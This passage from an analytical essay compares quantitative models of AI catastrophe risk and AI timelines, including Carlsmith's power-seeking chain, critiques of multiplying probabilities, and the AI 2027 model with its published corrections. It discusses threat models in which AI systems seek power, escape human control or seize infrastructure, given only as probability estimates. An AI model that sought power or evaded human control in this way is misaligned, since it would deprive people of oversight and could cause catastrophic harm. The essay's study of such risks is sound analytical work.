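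### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the report, and most of them assigned their own probabilities to the steps. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The table shows four reviewers' estimates alongside Carlsmith's.

| | Feasible | Incentives | Hard to align | Major damage | Loss of control | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
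| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Aschenbrenner's overall probability of catastrophe is a tenth of Carlsmith's, but they give the same probabilities for three of the six steps. Aschenbrenner expects the technology later, thinks people would more easily regain control, and suspects that systems people couldn't correct would have values only subtly different from ours. Thorstad accepts that the technology is likely and that losing control would be catastrophic. Almost all of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's comes from two steps, where his probabilities are 400 and 80 times lower.

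If we knew only that one person estimates 5% and another 0.5%, we would see none of this. Of the models in the AI debate, I think Carlsmith's is the best evidence that writing assumptions down reveals where people disagree. But that doesn't mean they can settle the disagreement. Nobody has data on the chance that a trillion-dollar disaster turns into a permanent loss of control, and Kokotajlo's stated total is higher than the 44% his steps multiply to, partly because he distrusts the multiplication.

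### Whether long chains push the answer down

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made the main case against multiplying. His *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) argued that people trying to look reasonable tend to give each step a probability fairly close to 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1 in 64 (1.6%), and three to about 1 in 8 (12.5%). Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps. He calls this problem the multi-stage fallacy.

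Soares's own estimates came out lower when the argument had more steps. His figures of 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix multiply to 77%, while his quick figures for all six steps multiply to 69%.

A toy example shows how the fallacy works. Suppose that in half of all possible worlds people handle AI badly, and each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening. In the other half, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, each step has a 50% chance, and 50% multiplied by itself six times is 1.6%. But the chance of all six steps is 53% in the bad half and almost zero in the other, so the overall chance is about 27%. Multiplying does give the right answer if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The first is then 50%, the second 82% and the others about 90%, because every step that happens is evidence of being in the bad half. The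 mistake is failing to raise the later probabilities enough.

Carlsmith had warned about this bias in the report and had tried restating the argument as a list of reasons why humanity would be fine. Soares replied that the restatement changes nothing, because any one of those reasons is enough for survival. He said a fair test would be a chain in which people survive only if several things all go well. His example gave 50% to having at least 20 years to prepare, 75% to alignment being fairly easy and 60% to a competent research culture, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that people might well survive without all three. The forum wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts conjunctive chains like these with a 2022 post in which Soares treats catastrophe as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several conditions is enough to cause it.

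Carlsmith answered the main charge by pointing out that some events really do require many things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery. A forecast that ignored the separate conditions would be far too high. The task is to divide an argument where it naturally divides, and he thought even the shortest version needs about three separate claims. He saw no reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives. He also doubted that scenarios outside his six steps account for more than half of the total risk. If they accounted for half, the total would be about 10%.

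Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, wrote under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the probabilities he gave the steps multiplied to 0.4%, when he would have predicted a couple of percent. He was open to the possibility that the many steps had biased him downward, and Carlsmith agreed that they might have. However, a forecaster in the earlier thread said that breaking questions into steps is a standard technique because people tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. On that view, the chain corrected an overestimate in Garfinkel's intuition. Soares's objection is a reason to doubt the total, but it can't establish how far, or even in which direction, to adjust it.

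### Ranges instead of single numbers

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by a writer with a background in health economics, examines what happens when each step has a range of possible values. The writer searched online forums for explicit models of AI catastrophe and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that put new numbers into it. The writer then surveyed people on each step and, using a method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, looked at the whole distribution of possible totals instead of a single product.

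Forty-two people answered the survey, and 14 described themselves as at least marginal experts. The survey assumed that AI would be invented, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose. The average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7%. But the essay's best estimate of the risk is 1.6%, and it concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

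The toy example shows how both can be true. Each of the six steps is again either 10% or 90%, but now a separate coin toss decides each one. A typical set of tosses gives three high values and three low ones, which multiply to 0.07%. The average over all sets is 1.6%, and more than half of it comes from the one set in 64 in which every step is high. One low value is enough to make the product small, so in most possible worlds the risk is much lower than the average.

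The essayist's conclusion that people worried about AI systematically overestimate the risk doesn't follow. When the steps vary independently, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so using ranges leaves the average at 18.7%. A respondent who accepts all the survey's numbers should still put her chance of experiencing a catastrophe at 18.7%, because that chance is an expected value, which requires an ordinary average. The distribution is useful for deciding what to research. If the danger is concentrated in a minority of possible worlds, finding out which kind we live in is very valuable, and the essayist sensibly recommends research on whether alignment is easy.

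The size of the gap also depends on treating the steps as independent, an assumption Soares disputes. In the toy example, flipping a separate coin for each step gives an average of 1.6%, while flipping one coin for all six gives 27%. The published reviews allow a rough check, since ten people, including Carlsmith, gave a probability for every step. Multiplying each person's own probabilities gives products that average 10.6%. Shuffling the answers, so that one person's view of alignment is combined with another's view of disempowerment, lowers the average to 5.6%, because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others. The median of the ten products is about 4%, so the typical answer is still below the average, but by a factor of two or three instead of the essay's twelve.

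The same correlation may explain why the survey's respondents gave a somewhat higher average when asked directly about the overall risk (23.2%) than the figure from the separate steps (18.7%). This gap would appear even if every respondent were perfectly consistent, as long as the pessimists were pessimistic about every step, though Soares might attribute it to the bias he describes.

### When alignment can come first

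The same writer then kept the survey but changed the model's structure. In Carlsmith's chain, whether alignment is hard is settled once, and time plays no part after that. The second essay turns the chain into a race among three processes. One passes through Carlsmith's steps toward catastrophe, another moves toward a lasting solution to alignment, and the third represents unrelated disasters such as asteroids or pandemics. Each stage takes an uncertain amount of time. The simulation runs the race thousands of times and records which process finishes first.

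This cuts the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%, about a third, without anybody changing their mind about any step. The risk falls because, in some worlds that would have ended in catastrophe, people now solve alignment beforehand or some other disaster happens first. If alignment and catastrophe each had a constant yearly chance of arriving, a fall of a third would mean that alignment was half as likely as catastrophe to arrive in any given year.

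Unlike the original chain, the race can represent a pause, since extra years help the alignment runner. Its result also depends on structural choices. The writer gives alignment unlimited time to succeed in worlds where the first danger passes, but gives the AI runner only one attempt. If later systems brought one more independent attempt at the same odds, the 9.8% would become 18.6%. The writer admits that treating alignment as a single discovery that removes all danger is unrealistic. The essay does succeed in its more modest aim of showing that a model's structure deserves as much criticism as its numbers.

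### The adjustable version

Martin, Chrisman and Englander claimed that a shared model can overcome entrenched disagreement. They built one on Carlsmith's six steps as part of a project called Modeling Transformative AI Risk. Readers can replace any probability in the model and see how the total changes. The model also includes a second layer of uncertainty for the variation between experts, because two specialists may put the same step at 15% and 80%. Two meteorologists forecasting rain would very rarely differ that much.

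Participants in a workshop on the model recommended giving equal weight to Carlsmith's detailed argument and to broader reasons for doubt, such as the poor record of long-range predictions and the calm of financial markets. If those broader reasons led to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, equal weighting would lower Carlsmith's 5.1% to about 2.7%. Equal weighting can never cut an estimate by more than half, however low the other estimate is. A skeptic who thinks the risk is one in a million must therefore give the detailed argument almost no weight, which is a much stronger position than doubting it.

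Workshop participants also found problems that users could not fix by adjusting the inputs the builders had included. A takeover by persuasion and economic pressure might never cause a trillion dollars of visible damage, so the fourth step fits it badly. Alignment could be hard in general while some careful developers still manage it and use their systems for defense, which would change the odds of every later step. The participants suggested splitting the alignment step in two.

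A commenter proposed using this model to settle the bet on whether Cowen would concede that a model existed. Another participant thought Cowen should accept it, arguing that nobody has equations for whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a nuclear weapon, and that COVID models also combined equations for infection with guesses about how people would behave. A fair standard would ask for technical models of technical questions and expert judgment about political ones. That seems reasonable to me, but the model still doesn't meet Cowen's other requirement, since no data could yet count against most of Carlsmith's steps.

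The claim that a model brought about the agreement on California's oil platforms comes only from Martin and colleagues. California did pass the resulting law, AB 2503, in 2010. But Chrisman, one of the three authors, is an executive at Lumina, which sells the modeling software they used, and they quote none of the 22 organizations and don't describe the position each held beforehand. Money, new leadership or exhaustion after decades of impasse could also have moved the parties.

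Even if the model deserves all the credit, it addressed an easier problem. Engineers can estimate what removing a platform costs, and biologists can count the fish living around its legs. Once the parties agreed on such facts, they could bargain over what they wanted. In the AI case, everyone wants to avoid the catastrophe, but they disagree about the facts.

### Too unreliable for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They don't object to the estimates as academic work or as a guide for private decisions. But they argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification and should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans the open release of AI models,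 for example, the companies and users it burdens can ask how the 10% estimate was reached.

They see only three possible answers. A forecaster can count similar past events, as car insurers do. But nothing like extinction by AI has happened, and the usual comparisons, such as extinct animals or the industrial revolution, are little help in judging whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate from a reliable theory. This works for asteroid impacts because astronomers have seen thousands of small ones and understand how frequency falls with size, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and government.

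That leaves judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the forecasting tournament described earlier, the middle half of the specialists' estimates of the probability of extinction by AI ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the forecasters' written explanations were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. The institute's survey of the public showed that estimates also change with the answer format.

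Narayanan and Kapoor show why a good track record can't justify a forecaster's unexplained estimate of a rare event. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answered different sets of questions, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better one ahead under a common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. If they answered the same questions, it would still take roughly 100,000. Someone who rates one-in-a-million risks at 1% can therefore have an excellent record. The scoring may even encourage this, since a logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting, which probably inflates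 the estimates.

Carlsmith's chain meets part of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand. He explains each number, and a citizen who rejects his conclusion can say which step she rejects. The numbers are still judgments, as he says. I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no government should present 5% or 10% as a finding. Their argument is weaker if they mean that governments can do without probabilities, since a decision to leave AI alone also assumes something about the risk.

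A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus made that point in a personal reply. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk "negligible" and say that restricting AI development would increase it, and both claims are forecasts without numbers. Words are poor substitutes for numbers, because people understand phrases such as "very unlikely" quite differently. The product manager also praises the way probabilities change as events unfold. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, less than two weeks before the invasion.

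The Ukrainian example doesn't answer the objection, since wars have precedents and that question was resolved within weeks. The reply's better argument is that people who disagree about extinction can forecast nearer events that would change their minds. In its example, one person puts the risk at one in a million and another puts it at 10%, and both consider an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first thinks such an attack has a 1% chance, and would raise her estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The second expects the attack, so it would barely change his estimate.

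Those numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times what the first person claims to believe. The mistake supports writing probabilities down, because nobody could have caught it if she had said only that catastrophe was very unlikely and that a cyberattack would worry her.

### Pricing disasters that haven't happened

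Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) accept much of the diagnosis in *Dark Speculation* and propose a remedy. They say the trouble begins before anyone chooses a probability, because analysts can't list the disasters that frontier AI might cause. People also tend to assume that the worst thing they have seen is the worst that can happen, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

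Carpenter and colleagues take terrorism insurance as their precedent. Under a US federal program, insurers have to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. One exercise describes a car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium, and gives the speed and direction of the wind. Carpenter and colleagues propose doing this continually for AI. One team would write detailed disaster scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Decision-makers would then combine the results. The teams would work independently so that the people who imagine a disaster are not the ones who judge its likelihood.

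The simplest version of their model comes from insurance mathematics:

$$X(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N(t)}Z_i$$

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of disasters up to time *t*, $Z_i$ is the damage from the *i*th, and *X*(*t*) is the total damage. An analyst who relies only on history assigns zero frequency, and therefore zero expected loss, to disasters that have never happened. If underwriters judged that one such disaster had a 1-in-500 chance each year and would cost $200 billion, it would add $400 million to expected yearly losses. Each round adds some previously unimagined disasters to the estimate.

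Adding steps to a chain like Carlsmith's can push the total probability too low, while adding scenarios to a list can push it too high, and a team can always write another scenario. Carpenter and colleagues expect the underwriters to prevent an inflated total by giving implausible scenarios low probabilities. They also want scenarios with many causes and possible countermeasures, which make it easier to see what would have to go wrong. Scenario exercises can reduce fear too. In one that they cite, RAND asked teams to plan a biological attack and found that access to a language model made little difference to their plans.

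The process answers Narayanan and Kapoor on one point, since each number would come with a story that the public could examine. But it doesn't give underwriters a way to find the probability. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate what the bomb would cost them, not how likely it is. Damage is easier to estimate because insurers know what the buildings are worth and how many people work in them. Carpenter and colleagues concede that their approach can't eliminate deep ambiguity.

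Extinction fits the insurance scheme poorly because no insurer would be left to pay a claim. Disasters on the scale of Carlsmith's fourth step fit better, because underwriters could estimate the cost of an AI system seizing infrastructure or stealing money on a large scale, and smaller incidents of the same kind would give them some evidence about frequency. Insurers have no practice in judging whether people would then regain control, which is the fifth step and the subject of much of Carlsmith's argument with Soares.

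## AI timeline models that readers can run themselves

Martin and colleagues let readers replace Carlsmith's probabilities with their own, but few events in the next several years could show whose numbers were better. Timeline models forecast when AI will reach some level of ability, so their dates can turn out wrong. Several model builders have published the spreadsheet, code or web page behind their dates. Critics can then change the assumptions and show what follows, which is more useful than saying that a date looks implausible.

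### Forecasting from computing power

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a human brain, and when a developer could afford it. She combined several guesses about the requirement, ranging from the computation one brain performs while growing up to all the computation of evolution. She then projected chip prices, training budgets and the quality of algorithms. She counted better algorithms as extra computing power because they get the same result with less of it. Forecasters call the combined total of computing power and algorithmic gains "effective compute". Her median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post comparing forecasting methods.

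A toy version shows what such a date depends on. If the requirement is *R* times today's largest training run, and effective compute doubles every *d* years, then

$$\text{years to wait}=d\,\log_2 R$$

If the requirement *R* is a billion and the doubling time *d* is one year, the wait is 30 years. Raising the requirement a hundredfold adds less than seven years, while halving the doubling time cuts the wait from 30 years to 15. Readers of Cotra's report could change her weights on the guesses about the brain, which are very uncertain, or her trends, which look much more solid. In this formula, a modest error in the trends can matter more than a large error in the guesses about the brain.

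Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, kept this approach in his Full Takeoff Model but let AI speed up its own development. He divides research on AI software and chips into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI automates more of them, and the added research effort improves algorithms, which raises effective compute again. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the loop can speed up or die out. Users can change how fast research gets harder and how much more effective compute is needed to automate all of the tasks than to automate 20% of them. Davidson's own settings gave 2040 for AGI. GATE, a growth model that the research institute Epoch AI built on the same method, gives 2034 at its median settings.

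### The curve behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of its two endings, kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The supplements included a model, with code, for forecasting the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

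The simpler of the model's two methods extends a trend from METR, an organization that tests AI systems on tasks that people have also been timed on. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The model starts in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecaster then chooses the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose 10 years, and Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months.

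Both gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth, in which the doubling time stays the same, and about as much to a "superexponential" curve, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the second description implies. If $T_0$ is the first doubling time and *r* is 0.9, the time needed for *n* doublings is

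$$t_n=T_0\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

This never exceeds $T_0/(1-r)$, which is 45 months, however large *n* gets. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years from any starting point. The table gives the wait under each curve, before adding the speedup that AI brings to AI research.

| Start and finish | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
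| 15 minutes to 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds for a superhuman coder differ by a factor of 80, but on the superexponential curve this changes the arrival date by only eight months. When a Reddit user ran the actual code with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The rate at which doubling times shrink matters more. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months, and if each takes 20% less, after 22.5 months. Yet the original code used exactly 10% in every simulation.

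titotal found little support for the curve in the write-up. One argument was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if older models sat unreleased for longer, the true gaps between them were wider than the release dates suggest, so progress has been slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to delete that argument. Another was that an AI better than people at everything should have an infinite horizon, but the write-up itself doubted that METR's measure would ever show one.

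The model also fit past data poorly. It assumed AI was already speeding up AI research, and when titotal ran this part of the model backward, the result implied progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup was 3 to 30%. With the speedup included, the median superexponential curve missed METR's historical data altogether.

The second method, which Lifland and his colleagues preferred, was supposed to start from scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They fitted a curve to the scores to predict when AI would match the best human, but the simulation code used dates the forecasters entered themselves instead of the curve's result. titotal first called the write-up's account of this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because a table did list the dates. He also noticed that a widely shared graph of AI 2027's forecast did not come from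 the model. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%.

Finally, he drew six curves through METR's data, each with a plausible story behind it. The table gives the year each curve predicts for a superhuman coder.

| How the trend continues | At Jurkovic's threshold | At Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
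| AI 2027's superexponential curve, Jurkovic's settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

The mid-2026 dates have since passed without a superhuman coder. titotal endorsed none of the curves and declined to offer his own model, because he thought precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident. He wanted people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and he was troubled that some had based life decisions on AI 2027.

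### What the forecasters accepted

Lifland replied within hours for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but said that, despite his critique, they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland later edited the comment to say that the corrections might move their median forecast significantly.

The group's reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, gives its views as of late 2025 and traces the bad fit to a bug. The model interpolates between how much AI speeds up research now (a factor of 1.1) and how much a superhuman coder would (8.5). Halfway along, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Correcting this made the median date for a superhuman coder nine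 months later. With all the fixes, including some suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, the median at Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The group basically agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose and attributed it to a lack of time. It apologized for the graph and found another bug in the code that drew it. But it argued that the mistake had understated its case, because the graph showed faster growth in 2025 than the model predicted. New AI systems that landed on the graph's curve were therefore ahead of the model's predictions.

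The group moved away from titotal on the shape of the curve, and now thinks it should have given superexponential growth more weight than the original 45%. Its main reason depends on what a time horizon measures. The group defines a ten-year task as one that takes a skilled person ten years, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. titotal interpreted an infinite horizon as the ability to do a task that would take a person forever, which sounds absurd. If horizons measure difficulty, some tasks will always be too hard for an AI.

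Separating these two definitions helped, but it doesn't settle when growth becomes faster than exponential. A horizon that must eventually become infinite could grow exponentially for years first. Lifland estimated how much easier each doubling should get without looking at what his answers implied for the model. They implied that the formula speeds up growth too early, since he expects doublings to get substantially easier only at horizons of weeks to months. He looked for a better formula, found none as simple, and kept the old one with a slightly lower rate of 8%.

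The group also defended the nanosecond result, arguing that if each doubling gets easier as AI gets better, someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, so that it falls to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reaches 15 minutes. By this rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would have a first doubling time of about 16 years and would take more than 160 years to reach an infinite horizon. This is a good answer to titotal's objection, but it weakens the claim that anyone can substitute their own assumptions. The starting horizon and the doubling time look like separate inputs, but a user who changes only one gets a meaningless result without any warning.

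Even a single new data point was hard to interpret. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Counting from the release of the model with the 15-minute horizon, the group calculated a doubling time of 7 months, which matches the slow long-run trend. Counting from April, when its own simulation starts, the group got 4 months, which matches the fast recent trend. But in the second calculation, the group counted 1 April to 7 August as 3.2 months. The correct figure is 4.2 months, which gives a doubling time of 5.3 months, between the two trends.

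### Whether peer review would have caught the faults

Cowen had complained in 2023 that nobody had a model. In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), he quoted titotal at length and said the episode vindicated his view that talk of AI doom needs "traditional peer review and formal modeling". He called the first reply a "not very good non-response". AI 2027 already had a formal model, so the episode can support only his call for peer review.

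Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, answered Cowen in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*: "This is the peer! This is the review!" He thought that posting a flawed model got it a more careful examination than a journal would have given it. titotal read about 300 lines of code, rebuilt the equations, drew about a dozen graphs and wrote a critique nearly as long as the original write-up, which is more than most referees do. Review before publication also misses errors. Hundreds of people had commented on AI 2027 before it came out, though some saw only parts of it, and the unit error in Jones's paper on safety spending got past two conference discussants and into a scholarly volume.

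But a referee's routine request to show how the model fits the past would probably have exposed the worst bug. The group says it had not run the model backward before publishing and would have noticed the error if it had. A referee might also have asked what the RE-Bench curve was for. No review would have settled the dispute over the shape of the growth curve, because nobody has the data to settle it.

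The timing also supports Cowen's view. The critique appeared eleven weeks after AI 2027, which had already had most of its visitors by then. In November, the group added a notice that 2027 was its most likely year, not its median. titotal admits he was happy to ignore the work until it spread too far. A model that attracts less attention doesn't get a critic like him, as Houlden's faulty table on pausing shows. Publishing AI 2027 did expose its faults, with the help of public code and a cash reward, but that depended on a million people seeing the story first.

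### A second model and five more years

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the AI 2027 model with one that anyone can run on a website. It first forecasts when an AI will be able to take over all of a leading company's coding, a milestone it calls the automated coder. To do this, it extends METR's time-horizon trend and adjusts for slower growth in computing power and for AI's help with research. It then forecasts how long AI will take to match the best human researchers at choosing which experiments to run, and how fast AI will improve itself after that. Users can change the inputs, and those who share titotal's doubts can switch the time-horizon trend to plain exponential growth.

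At Lifland's median settings, the new model gives a superhuman coder in December 2031, while the old one gave January 2027 under the same superexponential assumption. The group attributes about two years of the five-year difference to a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation. It attributes a year each to slower projected growth in computing power and staff, to counting computing power for experiments as a limit on research, and to revised parameters. It attributes only 0.6 years to slower growth in horizons than it expected. Even if the lower projections of computing power count as new data, most of the change came from rebuilding the model.

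Part of the first item was an assumption that the group had not known it was making. The old model assumed that improving software never gets harder, so doubling research effort would double the pace of progress indefinitely. Davidson's model, which had inspired many of the group's choices, allowed for software getting harder to improve. Epstein's argument that explicit models expose assumptions therefore needs a qualification, because this assumption was in public code for months before the group found it by building a better version. Titotal's long list of faults does not include it.

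Rebuilding the model also changed its forecast for what follows automation. Let *b* be the time each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes one year and *b* is 0.7, roughly the old model's value, infinitely many doublings occur within about 3.3 years, by the same sum as in titotal's formula. The new model's median *b* for improvements in research judgment alone is 1.2, at which ten doublings would take 26 years, though in practice growing computing power would shorten that. About 38% of the simulations still have *b* below 1, so an explosion remains possible in the new model.

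### What moved the forecasts

In December, Kokotajlo noticed that the model conflicted with his intuition. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and wrote that he was "mostly just going with what the model says", though he still gave some weight to his feeling that automated coders were less than five years away.

That shift was soon reversed. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The update describes the change as a response to new evidence, and it puts the doubling time of METR's time horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. In December, Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown more likely than not, but had said that he would shorten his forecast if the trend continued at its current pace. Few AI forecasters commit themselves in advance like that.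 He also wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next update to move earlier too. In principle, a forecaster who expects to move his estimate in a particular direction should move it at once, and readers can't rerun the part of his forecast that rests on private information.

The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again, and the group said it was somewhat more confident because its modeling and evidence had improved.

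The other model builders also changed their forecasts. In August 2022, Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. She was now using a lower bar, an AI that automates research, and accounting for AI's help in developing AI. Deep learning had also kept improving. The table compares these changes.

| Forecast | Median before | Median after | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | 2050 | about 2040 | New definition, added feedback and new evidence |
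| Davidson's model, rerun by others | 2040 | around 2030 | Faster growth in computing power and algorithms |
| AI 2027 model, Lifland's settings | August 2027 | November 2029 | Corrected bugs and structure |
| New model, Lifland's median settings | January 2027 | December 2031 | Mostly new structure |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | late 2029 | mid-2028 | New evidence |

In one post, the AI Futures Project attributes the change in Davidson's row to faster progress than he expected. In another, it says his estimates of key parameters were wrong and correcting them gives the earlier date. Either way, only the inputs to his equations changed.

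The rows are hard to compare because they define their milestones differently. The superhuman coder of AI 2027 must be far faster and cheaper than people, while an automated coder only has to replace them, so the automated coder should arrive earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the superhuman coder was 2028 when AI 2027 came out, and his April 2026 median for the automated coder is also 2028. This is a later forecast than before, because he now expects the easier milestone about when he once expected the harder one.

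Kokotajlo has recalled that the group initially chose 2027 for the story because it was his median at the time, which rested on general arguments and a crude early version of the second method. The group did the fuller modeling while writing. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus guessed in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the date came from trying to make one nightmare vivid, not from a detailed mathematical estimate, and he was at least partly right. The supplements shouldn't count as the group's reason for believing in 2027, but they let readers test that belief.

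Lifland's forecasts still differ from his model's results. In December the new model gave late 2030 for the automated coder, and he moved that date to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 model, from December 2028 to 2030, and thinks events have supported it. Users of the website can change every input but not this adjustment, which depends on Lifland's judgment.

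### Who runs the models, and whether they come to agree

The group says that AI 2027 went viral but its timeline model did not. The people known to have run the code are mostly other forecasters and critics, and running it did not always reveal much. One of them, writing in *The practical value of flawed models*, found superexponential growth suspicious and set its probability to about zero, but still missed most of what titotal later found. Changing an input tests that input, but finding the interpolation bug, the fixed 10% and the unused benchmark required reading the code.

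Checking a timeline model takes more time than most people have. The blogger dynomight, in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, estimated that forming a worthwhile opinion on the technical dispute would take at least a couple of weeks, and did not try. As dynomight recalls, everyone cheered when AI 2027 appeared, then booed and called for peer review when the critique came out. Neither group could have checked the model before reacting.

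Those who did check it agreed quickly about matters of fact. Within months, titotal and the group had the same view of the interpolation, the RE-Bench step and the graph. They did not converge on the growth curve, since the group now gives the superexponential version more weight than before. The group did move its dates later, but mostly for reasons titotal hadn't raised. He offers no dates of his own, so nobody can say how far apart they are now.

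The new model does show how much the disputed curve affects the forecast. When Kokotajlo switched to exponential growth in December and kept his other settings, the forecast date for the automated coder moved back five years, to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030. If the fast trend holds, the choice of curve, which took up so much of titotal's critique, changes the date by only about a year, and it is more useful to ask whether the companies can keep up the pace. Kokotajlo had reason to doubt this in December because companies had recently begun to spend a much larger share of their training compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. They can't keep increasing that share once it takes up most of the training budget.

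People who already accept this way of forecasting can compare their numbers in detail. A commenter on the forum copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed his medians between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking more closely, he decided they were near Lifland's on both main milestones, though somewhat earlier for automated coding and somewhat later for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. He added that his views weren't very stable. Precise milestones made that comparison possible, but the commenter, Kokotajlo and Lifland share most of the assumptions that titotal and Marcus reject.

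Lifland's best argument for publishing a flawed model is that people act on some forecast anyway. His example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which is expensive and pays off over a whole career. A student who ignores AI as too speculative is assuming that AGI is far away, just as one who avoids long commitments is assuming that it may be close. titotal's advice to choose plans that survive extreme uncertainty is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether a student should enroll. For someone starting a three-year degree in the autumn of 2025, the original model gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder before the middle of the final year, and the corrected one gave about 30%.

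## Nuclear strategy at RAND in the 1950s

The AI timeline models have mostly influenced people who already build or criticize such models. Formal analysis of nuclear war had a wider influence because the US Air Force paid for it and acted on some of the results. Much of it came from RAND, a research organization in Santa Monica, California. RAND grew out of an Air Force project to keep scientists working on military problems after the Second World War, and its analysts called their method systems analysis.

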